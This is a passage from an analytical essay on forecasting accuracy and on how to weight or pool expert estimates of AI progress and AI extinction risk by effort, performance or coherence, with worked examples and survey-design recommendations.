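Random assignment removes this difficulty. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), some volunteers received about 45 minutes of training in probability and some worked in teams, regardless of their talent or enthusiasm. The training taught people to look for comparison classes, average several estimates when available, and watch for overconfidence. The table gives average first-year Brier scores for forecasts people made in the first and last weeks a question was open.

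| Condition | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, with training | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Team, with training | 0.35 | 0.19 |

For people working alone, training improved first-week scores by about 9%. That is a worthwhile gain from 45 minutes of training, since the benefit lasted through a season of about eight months. Working in teams helped most near the end, after members had shared news and argued about it. In the second year, training again improved the first-week scores of people working alone, from 0.46 to 0.42 (lower is better), but trained teams did worse than untrained ones, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.38.

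Training and teamwork still improved accuracy after the researchers controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question, so forecasting later or more often doesn't seem to fully explain the benefits. The training seems to have changed how people used their time. It may also have increased the time they spent on each question, because trained forecasters attempted fewer questions in the first year.

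The team experiments come closer to testing whether more time improves accuracy, because team members also deliberated longer. In the 2015 analysis, longer deliberation accounted for about a quarter of the benefit of being in a team (0.07 of 0.29). The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that teams help, because the organisers assigned people to teams at random but let them decide how long to think. None of these experiments assigned different amounts of thinking time to different groups.

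In one condition of the first-year experiment, forecasters worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts, which resembles Delphi feedback without the reasons. They were more accurate than those who worked alone without seeing it, but less accurate than those who could talk to each other in teams.

Forecasters who follow good practice can still score worse than those who don't, because of luck. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at around 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without a deadly clash. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of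 untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to forecasts of roughly 15% and 19%. The trained teams may well have estimated the risk better, but one event isn't enough to tell.

### Paying people to try harder

Experimenters can also pay people to try harder. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus of either up to $1.30 or up to $130 for good answers to problems that people often get wrong. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income. Everyone also worked on a different problem for no bonus.

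In one problem, 1% of 40-year-old women who go for screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%.

People tend to give far higher answers because they concentrate on the test result and neglect how rare the disease is. Someone makes the same kind of mistake if they estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from one vivid warning sign without asking how often such signs turn out to be harmless.

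The chance of winning $130 rather than $1.30 made people take about 40% longer, but it significantly improved their performance on only one of six tasks, a short test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Error rates at the highest stakes still ranged from 40% to 90%. Among people playing for the same amount, those who took longer did hardly any better. Participants playing for $130 were no more confident in their answers than the rest, perhaps because they sensed that taking longer had helped little.

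Experts on such experiments hadn't expected this. Enke and his colleagues asked 68 people, including professional experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% from no bonus to the small one, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one.

The most likely explanation is that more time helps people who could solve the problem but answered too fast, and does little for those who don't know the method. A student who hasn't learned to combine a base rate with a test result usually won't work out the formula in an extra minute. However, the experiment's data can rule out only gains larger than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task, and an 18-point gain would be worth having. A 40% increase in the time spent on a short puzzle is also very different from eight weeks of reading and debate.

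An older review, Camerer and Hogarth's *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (1999), reached a similar conclusion from many more tasks. It covered 74 studies in which researchers varied how much they paid for performance. Higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, though it tended to make answers less scattered. It helped most with tasks where diligence improves results, such as memorising a list or doing clerical work.

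Camerer and Hogarth compare mental effort to labour, and knowledge and skills to capital. More labour produces little without the right tools. In a study by Awasthi and Pratt that they cite, paying for correct answers raised the average time from 4.2 to 5.7 minutes, but the share of people making errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among participants who did well on a test of a relevant perceptual skill, that share fell from 44% to 21%. The same extra time helped some people much more than others, so a formula that gives everyone equal credit for time would misjudge both groups.

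Extra effort can even make forecasts less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from grades which students had won honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Participants who were paid ten cents for each correct answer tended to trust their own judgment more, and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth would like to see such results replicated, but the same pattern appears in other fields where experts try to improve on a simple rule.

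### Forecasts of AI progress

Murphy and colleagues run a panel on AI, and they knew how accurate part of their public sample had been in other studies. They wanted to know whether careless answers might explain why the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. If so, people with good records should have differed consistently from people with bad ones in their AI forecasts.

People's past accuracy was only weakly related to how much progress they expected. The correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how people ranked. People with better records expected slower progress on some questions, such as the use of driverless taxis and AI's share of electricity demand, and faster progress on others, such as investment in AI. These weak correlations are reassuring about the public's forecasts as a whole, though past accuracy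 reflects talent as much as effort.

People with better records also tended to give lower probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the dates in the survey. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems when the survey ran. In November 2026, AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert in 2025 had given a 60% chance of such a result by 2040, for a Brier score of 0.32. A quarter had given less than 30%, and would score worse than 0.98. So on this question, people with better records elsewhere tended to make slightly worse forecasts.

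FrontierMath, the set of hard mathematics problems, produced a bigger surprise. The best score was 19% when the panel began. For 2030, the median expert forecast 75% and the median member of the public 50%. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The experts' median forecast was therefore already at least 19 points too low, with more than four years to go.

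The panel's question covered only Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, which are easier than Tier 4. If the 94% refers to Tiers 1–3, the comparison is direct. If it includes Tier 4, or refers to Tier 4 alone, the score on the easier tiers was very probably at least as high. The median was too low in either case. However, 23% of the experts had put their central forecast at 90% or more, and a forecaster whose best guess was 75% may have thought 94% quite possible.

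Spending more time doesn't seem to have made forecasts more accurate. Superforecasters spent about twice as long on each survey as the experts, but Murphy and colleagues found that they expected slightly less progress than the experts did across the panel's questions. Todd's wider review of AI forecasts found that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace of progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had spent the most time on the panel's surveys and the public the least, so knowledge of the field seems to help more than an extra 46 minutes.

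The groups' forecasts can differ very little, as they did on one question in the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

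Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. People could follow the FrontierMath trend almost perfectly over one year, but over five years a small mistake about the trend could grow into a large error, and most of the panel seem to have made the same mistake.

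### Why more work can leave a group just as wrong

A simple model separates what effort can fix from what it can't. Suppose each forecast equals the truth plus an error b that everyone shares and a personal error with standard deviation s. If the personal errors are independent, the average of n forecasts has an expected squared error of

b² + s² / n.

If 300 forecasters have a shared error of 19 points and personal errors of 20 points, the typical error of their average is √(361 + 400/300), or 19.04 points. If everyone then works hard enough to halve their personal error, the typical error of the average falls only to 19.01 points, even though each forecaster has become much more reliable.

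This may be why higher pay can make answers less scattered without making them better on average. In a large survey, effort matters only if it reduces b. People can't reduce b by rereading information they all have, but they might by using a different method or new evidence. The company heads in Todd's review may have been closer because they had seen models that the panel hadn't, rather than because they spent longer on their forecasts.

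The 2025 panel's misses on mathematics show that a median forecast from hundreds of experts, with thousands of words of reasoning behind it, can be badly off in one direction. These misses aren't independent, because a single burst of progress caused them all, and one miss on one benchmark can't show that effort is useless.

### Forecasters with an exact budget

AI models could provide a cleaner test than people. A researcher can limit how much a model reasons or how many searches it runs, then give it the same question again with a larger limit. The forecaster's ability stays the same, so it can't distort the results as it does in comparisons between quick and slow people. Plotting the Brier score against the limit would show how much each additional search or page of reasoning improves accuracy, and where the gains stop.

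Such an experiment needs questions whose answers aren't known yet. If the event has already happened, a model that runs fifty searches is more likely than one that runs five to find a news report of the result, and the larger budget will look far more useful than it is. The experimenter also has to separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of repetition. Averaging ten short answers from one model reduces its personal error s but not b, which all ten answers share because they come from the same training. If the model underestimates AI progress in one answer, it will probably do so in the other nine.

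Even a clear result would apply mainly to that model and to questions that resolve within months. People get tired, lose interest, defend what they said last week and learn from colleagues, so the point at which a model stops improving is weak evidence of when an economist would stop improving.

### Risks that give no feedback

Good Judgment forecasters learned through practice. Those in the 2015 study answered an average of 121 questions and could see their new Brier scores and where they stood each time a question closed. The article cites an argument by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that people develop skill only with practice and in environments regular enough to learn from. Nobody has practised forecasting human extinction, and forecasters who are wrong about 2100 won't find out in time to improve.

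Some of the methods that worked in the tournament might also work for AI risk. Checking that probabilities add up is as useful there as it is for elections, and so is arguing with people who know different things. The first lesson of the training, to find a comparison class, is much harder to apply. A forecaster could compare AI with earlier inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity, or with the arrival of humans, after which many other species died out. The two comparisons suggest very different probabilities. An hour of work on either would produce a more elaborate rationale, but there is no result to show which comparison was better. By Camerer and Hogarth's account, effort should help least in such cases, because nobody knows which methods the task requires.

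Accuracy on ordinary questions is also a weak guide to how well someone judges tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 3% chance. Even if the second forecaster is right, there is about a 5% chance that none of 100 such disasters will happen. Telling the two forecasters apart therefore takes on the order of a hundred comparable questions, and there are no such questions for extinction.

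Such differences barely affect the Brier score. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median AI expert gave 3%. The experts will have the better score if humanity doesn't survive, but nobody will be able to calculate it. If humanity survives, the forecasts will score 0.00003 and 0.0018. That gap is less than a twentieth of the improvement that 45 minutes of training produced in the first week of an ordinary question.

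## How to discount or reweight estimates by effort

A reader who learns that an expert spent ninety seconds on an estimate will probably want to discount it. An analyst can do this by giving the estimate less weight when pooling it with others, by keeping the weights unchanged and reporting more uncertainty around the pooled figure, or by changing the estimate itself, for instance from 5% to 3%.

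To give hurried estimates less weight, an analyst only has to believe that they contain larger errors. Five estimates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50% average 0.87% in log-odds. If the person who said 50% was in a hurry and the analyst gives that estimate half weight, the average falls to 0.52%. If the person who said 0.01% was the one in a hurry, the same rule raises the average.

Widening the uncertainty is an even smaller adjustment, because it leaves the central figure unchanged. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in their panel's forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51% to disagreement between experts. If a reader thinks hurried experts understate their own uncertainty, and that the first part should be twice as large, the total variance rises by 49% and the standard deviation of the pooled forecast rises by about 22%.

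Changing the estimate itself is much riskier, because the analyst has to know which way hurried people err and by how much. Suppose she thinks a reported 5% was pulled toward a default of 50%. If respondents put 95% of the weight on their own belief and the rest on the default, their belief was 2.6%. At a weight of 92% it was 1.1%, at 90% it was zero, and at 85% it would be negative, which is impossible. If the pull works on log-odds instead, a weight of 90% implies a belief of 3.7% rather than zero. If the default was 5%, a reported 5% needs no correction. Nobody has measured the weight, the scale or the default for questions about extinction, so a corrected figure would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions.

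### An error model for effort weights

Weighting answers by hours worked seems natural, but it implies that an eight-hour answer deserves 32 times the weight of a fifteen-minute one. A simple model gives a more sensible ratio. Suppose each person's answer, in log-odds, equals the truth plus two independent errors. One is a lasting personal error with variance τ², such as a fondness for a bad analogy, which more hours don't remove. The other shrinks with work, as if each hour were a fresh attempt and the person averaged the attempts. After t hours its variance is σ²/t, so the variance of the whole answer is

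V = τ² + σ²/t.

When experts' errors are independent, the variance of a weighted average of their estimates is the sum of each expert's squared weight times V, the variance of that expert's error. Weights proportional to 1/V minimize this sum.

With τ² = σ² = 1, a fifteen-minute answer has a variance of 1 + 1/0.25 = 5, and an eight-hour answer has a variance of 1 + 1/8 = 1.125. The longer answer should get about 4.4 times the weight (5/1.125). If an analyst pools these two answers, the average has a variance of 0.92 with the model's weights, 1.06 with weights proportional to hours, and 1.53 with equal weights.

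The weights depend heavily on τ² and σ². The table gives the weight of an answer relative to a fifteen-minute answer, with σ² = 1 throughout.

| Time spent | τ² = 0.1 | τ² = 1 | τ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 44 minutes | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 hours | 6.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 hours | 18.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 80 hours | 36.4 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column is probably the most realistic for AI risk. In the Good Judgment Project, time spent on a question had little to do with accuracy once the researchers controlled for ability and updating. In the debate between sceptics and people worried about AI, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and still gave estimates from 0.0001% to 2%, a range of about ten units of log-odds. Lasting personal differences must be large for people to remain that far apart. If so, even an estimate that took a very long time deserves only about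 twice the weight of a quick one.

An analyst with many resolved questions could estimate the variances from the data. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) presents a hierarchical model for pooling experts' probabilities, and such a model could be extended to include working time. For extinction there are no outcomes to fit, but anyone with individual answers and completion times can make a rough check. If σ² is large, the slowest respondents should agree with one another much more than the fastest do. If both groups' answers are equally scattered, time does little to reduce personal error and equal weights are fine.

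The model gives large, quick surveys a lot of weight. With τ² = σ² = 1, the average estimate from the 2,778 AI researchers in the 2023 survey, at fifteen minutes each, would be as precise as the average from 625 people working eight hours each, but only if respondents' errors are independent.

Now add the shared error b, which more respondents can't average away. Person i's answer becomes L + b + eᵢ, where L is the true log-odds and eᵢ the personal error. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the pooled answer is

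Σ wᵢ(L + b + eᵢ) = L + b + Σ wᵢeᵢ.

The weights change only the last term, so reweighting cannot remove b. If everyone's odds are three times too high, the pooled odds will be about three times too high however the analyst weights slow and fast experts.

Published margins of error also omit b. In the journal version of the AI researcher survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) quote a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10% around the median 3% chance of extinction from AI that AI experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling the experts' answers at random and recalculating the median. It measures how much the median depends on which experts took part, but not how far they might all be wrong in the same direction.

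### A bound for readers without effort data

Most readers don't have completion times, but they can still work out how far removing the careless answers could move a median.

Suppose an analyst deletes 20 of 100 answers. If those were the 20 highest, the new median is the middle of the lowest 80, which is around the 40th answer in the original ranking. If they were the 20 lowest, it is around the 60th. In general, after someone drops a fraction f of the answers, the new median must lie between the

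(1 − f)/2 and (1 + f)/2

quantiles of the original sample, where a quantile of 0.4 is the 40th percentile. The same limits hold if the analyst only reduces the weight of those answers.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers reports enough of the distribution of answers to apply this bound. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run impact was 5%. According to Grace and colleagues, 57.8% of respondents gave it at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. An analyst could therefore delete any 15% of the answers, and the median would still be at least 5% and below 10%. Pushing it below 5% would require deleting nearly 16% of the sample, all from the high end.

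The questions that mention only extinction or similar disempowerment are less stable. The last column shows what share of the sample an analyst would have to delete from the low end to raise the median to 10%.

| Event | Median | Answers of 10% or more | Share to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact | 5% | 38% | 24% |
| Extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 41% | 18% |
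| Extinction or similar at any time | 5% | 47% | 6% |

Six percent of the answers to the last question is about 80 people, a slightly smaller share than the 7% of the whole sample who mistakenly gave probabilities that fell over time. Removing everyone who made that mistake could double the headline figure if nearly all of them had given low extinction estimates. Nothing suggests that they had, and the individual responses would show whether they did.

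Heavier filtering could change the median much more. If a reader believes that half of the respondents were careless, the median of the other half could lie anywhere between the original quartiles. For extinction at any time, the quartiles are 19 percentage points apart. The lower quartile must be between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper one is between 19% and 24%. The careful half's median could therefore be close to zero or about 20%.

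These are worst cases. If careless people give much the same answers as careful ones, removing them hardly changes the median. AI Impacts, for example, found that people who had given the subject little prior thought also had a median of 5%. The bound also doesn't help if we suspect that everyone hurried, because f is then 1 and no careful answers remain.

### Two groups and eight answers

The debate project shows how much the result depends on choices other than effort. The median sceptic ended at 0.12% after a median of 80 hours, and the median concerned participant at 20% after 31. Treat each group as one forecaster. Weighted equally, they average 10.1%. Weighted by hours, they average

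(80 × 0.12% + 31 × 20%) / (80 + 31) = 5.7%.

The log-odds of the two estimates are −6.72 and −1.39. Their equally weighted average is −4.06, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%, and their hours-weighted average is −5.23, or 0.5%.

| Weights | Average of percentages | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Error model with τ² = σ² = 1 | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Hours in the project | 5.7% | 0.5% |
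| Hours including invented prior work | 18.8% | 15% |

With equal weights, pooling the estimates in log-odds instead of percentages divides the result by six. Weighting by hours instead of equally divides it by less than two in percentages and by about three in log-odds. The pooling rule therefore matters at least as much as the weights, but readers can't tell that from a headline that mentions only effort weighting. In the error model, both groups worked so long that the difference in hours barely matters.

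The last row adds the invented figures for prior work from the earlier comparison of the two sides, 2,000 hours for a concerned participant and 50 for a sceptic. This raises the hours-weighted result in log-odds from 0.5% to 15%. An analyst can't replace these figures by assuming that all AI experts have spent years thinking about relevant questions, since many in Field's survey knew little about the core ideas of AI safety.

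The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) already pools its members' estimates with a rule close to the log-odds average. It uses the geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. For unintentional biological and chemical risks, three forecasters gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the group reported 2.6%. An ordinary average would have been 4.3%.

A more basic problem with ordinary averages is that any weighted average of two or more different reliable forecasts is itself unreliable. Forecasts are reliable if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites a proof of this result by Ranjan and Gneiting. Suppose an event happens in 10% of similar cases, and two analysts with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 30%. Each analyst's evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9. Combining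 both pieces of evidence multiplies the odds twice and gives 62%, but the average is still 30%.

Statisticians correct for this by extremizing, or moving the pooled estimate further from 50%, for example by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5. In the two-group example, that would turn 1.7% into 0.2%. An analyst can choose the multiplier that would have worked best on questions with known answers, but she would have to guess one for extinction. People who have read the same essays also don't have the independent evidence that would justify extremizing.

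It may be better not to pool these two groups. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, so their average doesn't estimate the opinion of any larger population. The exact figure also may not matter much for policy. One sceptic quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, and a government that agrees can act without choosing a row of the table.

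### Weights based on performance

An exclusion rule, such as the one on Murphy's panel, is the crudest form of weighting because it gives every answer a weight of one or zero. Roger Cooke's classical model derives finer weights from experts' answers to calibration questions. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* explains that each expert receives a calibration score for statistical accuracy and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The weight is usually the product of the two. An expert with a calibration score of 0.5 and an information score of 1 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with scores of 0.05 and 2 gets 0.1, so the first has 83% of their combined weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands and information scores rarely do, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

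The evidence for performance weights is better than for any weights based on time. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* covers 33 professional studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of them. That comparison favours performance weights because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result, so an expert's lucky answer could raise both that expert's weight and the pooled score. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the calibration questions and scores the pooled answers on the rest. In that test, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy and informativeness.

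Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested this with 49 studies. They repeatedly shuffled each panel's answers among invented experts, who might have one real expert's answer to the first question and another's to the second. This kept all the answers but removed any consistent differences in skill. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones by far more than chance would produce, so good performance was not just luck.

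Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) describe the model as a key aid to decisions during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Volcanologists can write calibration questions about other eruptions. AI researchers could write them about benchmarks, computing costs or company revenues, but skill at answering those may be weak evidence of skill at estimating extinction risk. In the 2022 tournament, for example, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their risk estimates, so weighting by accuracy would change the average estimate little, except by chance. Hanea and Nane also call the method fairly demanding, which is a drawback for a survey of thousands of people.

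David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed a different measure in 2015. They calculate how much worse the group's score would have been without a given person, and average that over many questions. Suppose three people give 60%, 70% and 20% to an event that happens. Their mean is 50%, for a Brier score of 0.5. Without the person who said 70%, the mean would be 40% and the score 0.72, so that person contributed 0.22. Without the person who said 20%, the score would be 0.245, so that person contributed −0.255. Budescu and Chen drop people whose average contribution is negative and weight the others by their average contribution.

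Contribution weights beat both unweighted averages and weights based on each person's own accuracy when 1,233 people forecast almost 200 current events. Someone who always submits the average of everyone else's answers contributes exactly zero, however long they appear to work, which is useful now that respondents can ask a chatbot for a number. But contribution weights need a long record of resolved questions, and one person's contribution depends on who else is in the group. For example, a superforecaster might contribute a lot to a group of AI researchers but nothing to a group of other superforecasters.

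### Weights based on coherence and reasoning

Coherence weights don't require resolved questions, which makes them more attractive for risks that give no feedback. An analyst asks each person for several related probabilities and finds the nearest set that is consistent. For example, if someone gives a 30% chance that an event will happen and an 80% chance that it won't, the probabilities add up to 110%, and the nearest coherent pair is 25% and 75%. A larger correction means the person's answers were less coherent, so the analyst can give that person less weight.

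Correcting a whole panel is much harder than correcting one pair, because the forecasts may concern many overlapping events. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* notes that an earlier program needed many hours for a panel of reasonable size, and derives a faster method. Karvetski and three colleagues reported in 2013 that asking people for extra related probabilities, correcting them and weighting people by coherence improved forecasts by up to 30% over a simple average. They suggested using the same method to address the problem of people writing 50% when they have no idea.

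That gain is promising, but it came from questions with known answers. The extra questions also make a survey longer, so a study might get more coherent answers from fewer people. Coherence weights seem most useful for giving less weight to people who misunderstood the task, and least useful for telling careful sceptics from careless ones.

Rationale quality is a weaker basis for weights, because even the features that best predicted accuracy correlated only modestly with it. An analyst could use rationale scores to adjust weights slightly, but counting the best writers ten times as much as the worst would go far beyond that evidence. For AI risk, such weighting would also favour estimates based on whichever comparison class the judges preferred.

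The simplest alternative to reweighting is to publish the median estimate for each effort group. A survey could report the median extinction estimates of the fastest, middle and slowest thirds of respondents. If these are 5%, 5% and 4%, weighting by effort would barely change the overall estimate. If they are 10%, 5% and 0.5%, readers should want to know why before anyone averages them. However, medians from small groups are noisy, and a difference between the groups would not show that effort caused it.

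*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a scoping review, cites a paper on whether anything can beat the simple average. Performance and contribution weights sometimes beat it for forecasts with a scoring record. For extinction forecasts, reporting the median for each effort group is the safest choice, because readers don't have to assume that the slow respondents are right.

### Gaming, motivation and hindsight

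Weighting estimates by working time gives respondents a reason to inflate it. Someone who wants to promote or prevent AI regulation can leave the survey window open without working. Organisers can reduce the temptation by not announcing the weights and by capping them so that time beyond an hour or two adds nothing. The error model justifies such a cap, since its weights level off anyway. Performance weights are harder to game because experts need correct answers to earn them, and Cooke designed his so that, over many questions, experts do best by reporting what they believe.

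A second objection is that effort weights favour people who care about the topic. Suppose 100 worried researchers believe the risk is 20% and spend 40 minutes on a survey, while 100 unworried ones believe it is 0.5% and spend 10 minutes because they find the question silly. The equal average is 10.3%, and weighting by time raises it to 16.1% although nobody has learned anything. In the debate project, the weights would have favoured the sceptics, who worked longer. An analyst can reduce this bias by asking about prior interest and comparing slow with fast respondents who reported the same level of it, but only randomly assigning working time would remove the bias.

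The most serious danger is probably choosing a filter after seeing the results, because someone could then reach the figure they wanted through steps that are each defensible. In the debate project, weighting by hours and averaging the log-odds gives 0.5%, while relying on prior experience and averaging the percentages gives 18.8%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the curve-fitting and averaging behind the AI researcher survey's dates require a number of judgment calls. Using a time cutoff to account for effort adds another, and cutoffs of 5, 8 and 10 minutes would give three more versions of every result.

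The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. Grace and colleagues preregistered their survey and its analysis, so adding an effort rule to the plan for a future wave would take almost no extra work. The plan should name the proxy, the cutoff, the pooling rule and how to treat people who decline to answer questions. For data that are already public, an analyst can choose the rule using answers to unrelated questions, such as when a robot will fold laundry, and then apply it once to the extinction answers.

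A preregistered rule can still be bad. A team could commit in advance to excluding everyone who took under ten minutes and so lose its best-informed experts. If the team publishes the unfiltered median next to the filtered one, readers who distrust the rule can use the unfiltered median.

### What a study should publish

Organisers could let readers do most of these calculations by publishing a few things they usually have already:

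- the time each respondent spent on the risk question itself, as well as on the whole survey, and whether the timer counted work done elsewhere
- each respondent's prior thought about the topic, recorded before they see the question
- the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the answers, with the number of people who gave exactly 0% or 50%
- the rule for excluding people, the number excluded, and the results with and without them
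- medians for fast, middling and slow respondents, with the size of each group
- every respondent's first and final answers, anonymised, if the study lets people revise them.

The percentiles matter most to readers who have only the published summary and need them to calculate the median bound. For example, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives its expert panel's median estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The medians are 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. From these alone, a reader can't tell whether removing a tenth of the panel could close the gap or would barely narrow it.

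Individual answers with completion times would be better still, though they carry some privacy risk on a small panel of well-known people. Rounding the times to the nearest five minutes would make people harder to identify and leave enough detail for the error model.

### More people or more hours

An organiser with a fixed budget must choose between many quick answers and a few slow ones. Suppose she has $100,000, pays experts $100 an hour, and spends another $100 to recruit each one. Under the error model with τ² = σ² = 1, the variance of the average is V, the variance of one person's estimate, divided by the number of people.

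| Time per person | Cost per person | People | Variance of one answer | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $125 | 800 | 5 | 0.006 |
| 1 hour | $200 | 500 | 2 | 0.004 |
| 8 hours | $900 | 111 | 1.125 | 0.010 |

One hour is the best of the three. If recruiting someone costs as much as c hours of work, the best time per person in this model is

t = (σ/τ) × √c,

which is exactly one hour here. If recruitment were free, the formula would give zero, meaning that she should always prefer more people and shorter surveys. If lasting personal error were larger, with τ² = 4, the best time would fall to half an hour.

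These differences hardly matter once she allows for shared error. If b has a variance of 1, the total variance is 1.006, 1.004 or 1.010. All three surveys would typically miss the truth by about one unit of log-odds, a factor of about 2.7 in the odds. Surveying 500 people instead of 111 would barely improve the result.

For the same reason, the ranking would reverse if longer work reduced shared error even slightly. The eight-hour survey beats the one-hour survey if the extra seven hours reduce the variance of b by more than about 0.006, or 0.6%. The organiser's decision depends almost entirely on whether people who work longer correct the mistakes they have in common. Training, or discussion with people who hold different evidence, seems more likely to correct them than seven more hours with the same background material. She could spend the same $200 per person on 45 minutes of training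 and 15 minutes of answering, and would again need only a 0.6% reduction in shared variance to do better.

She could also use the money to test whether extra time changes the estimates. For $99,200, she could randomly assign 160 experts to answer in fifteen minutes and 88 to work for eight hours. In this model, the difference between the two groups' average log-odds would have a standard error of 0.21. The experiment would usually detect an effect that changed the average odds by a factor of 1.8 or more, provided that the eight-hour group didn't drop out much more often than the fifteen-minute group. For extinction, it could show only whether the answers changed. If she added a few questions that resolve within a year, she could also begin to test whether extra time made the answers more accurate.
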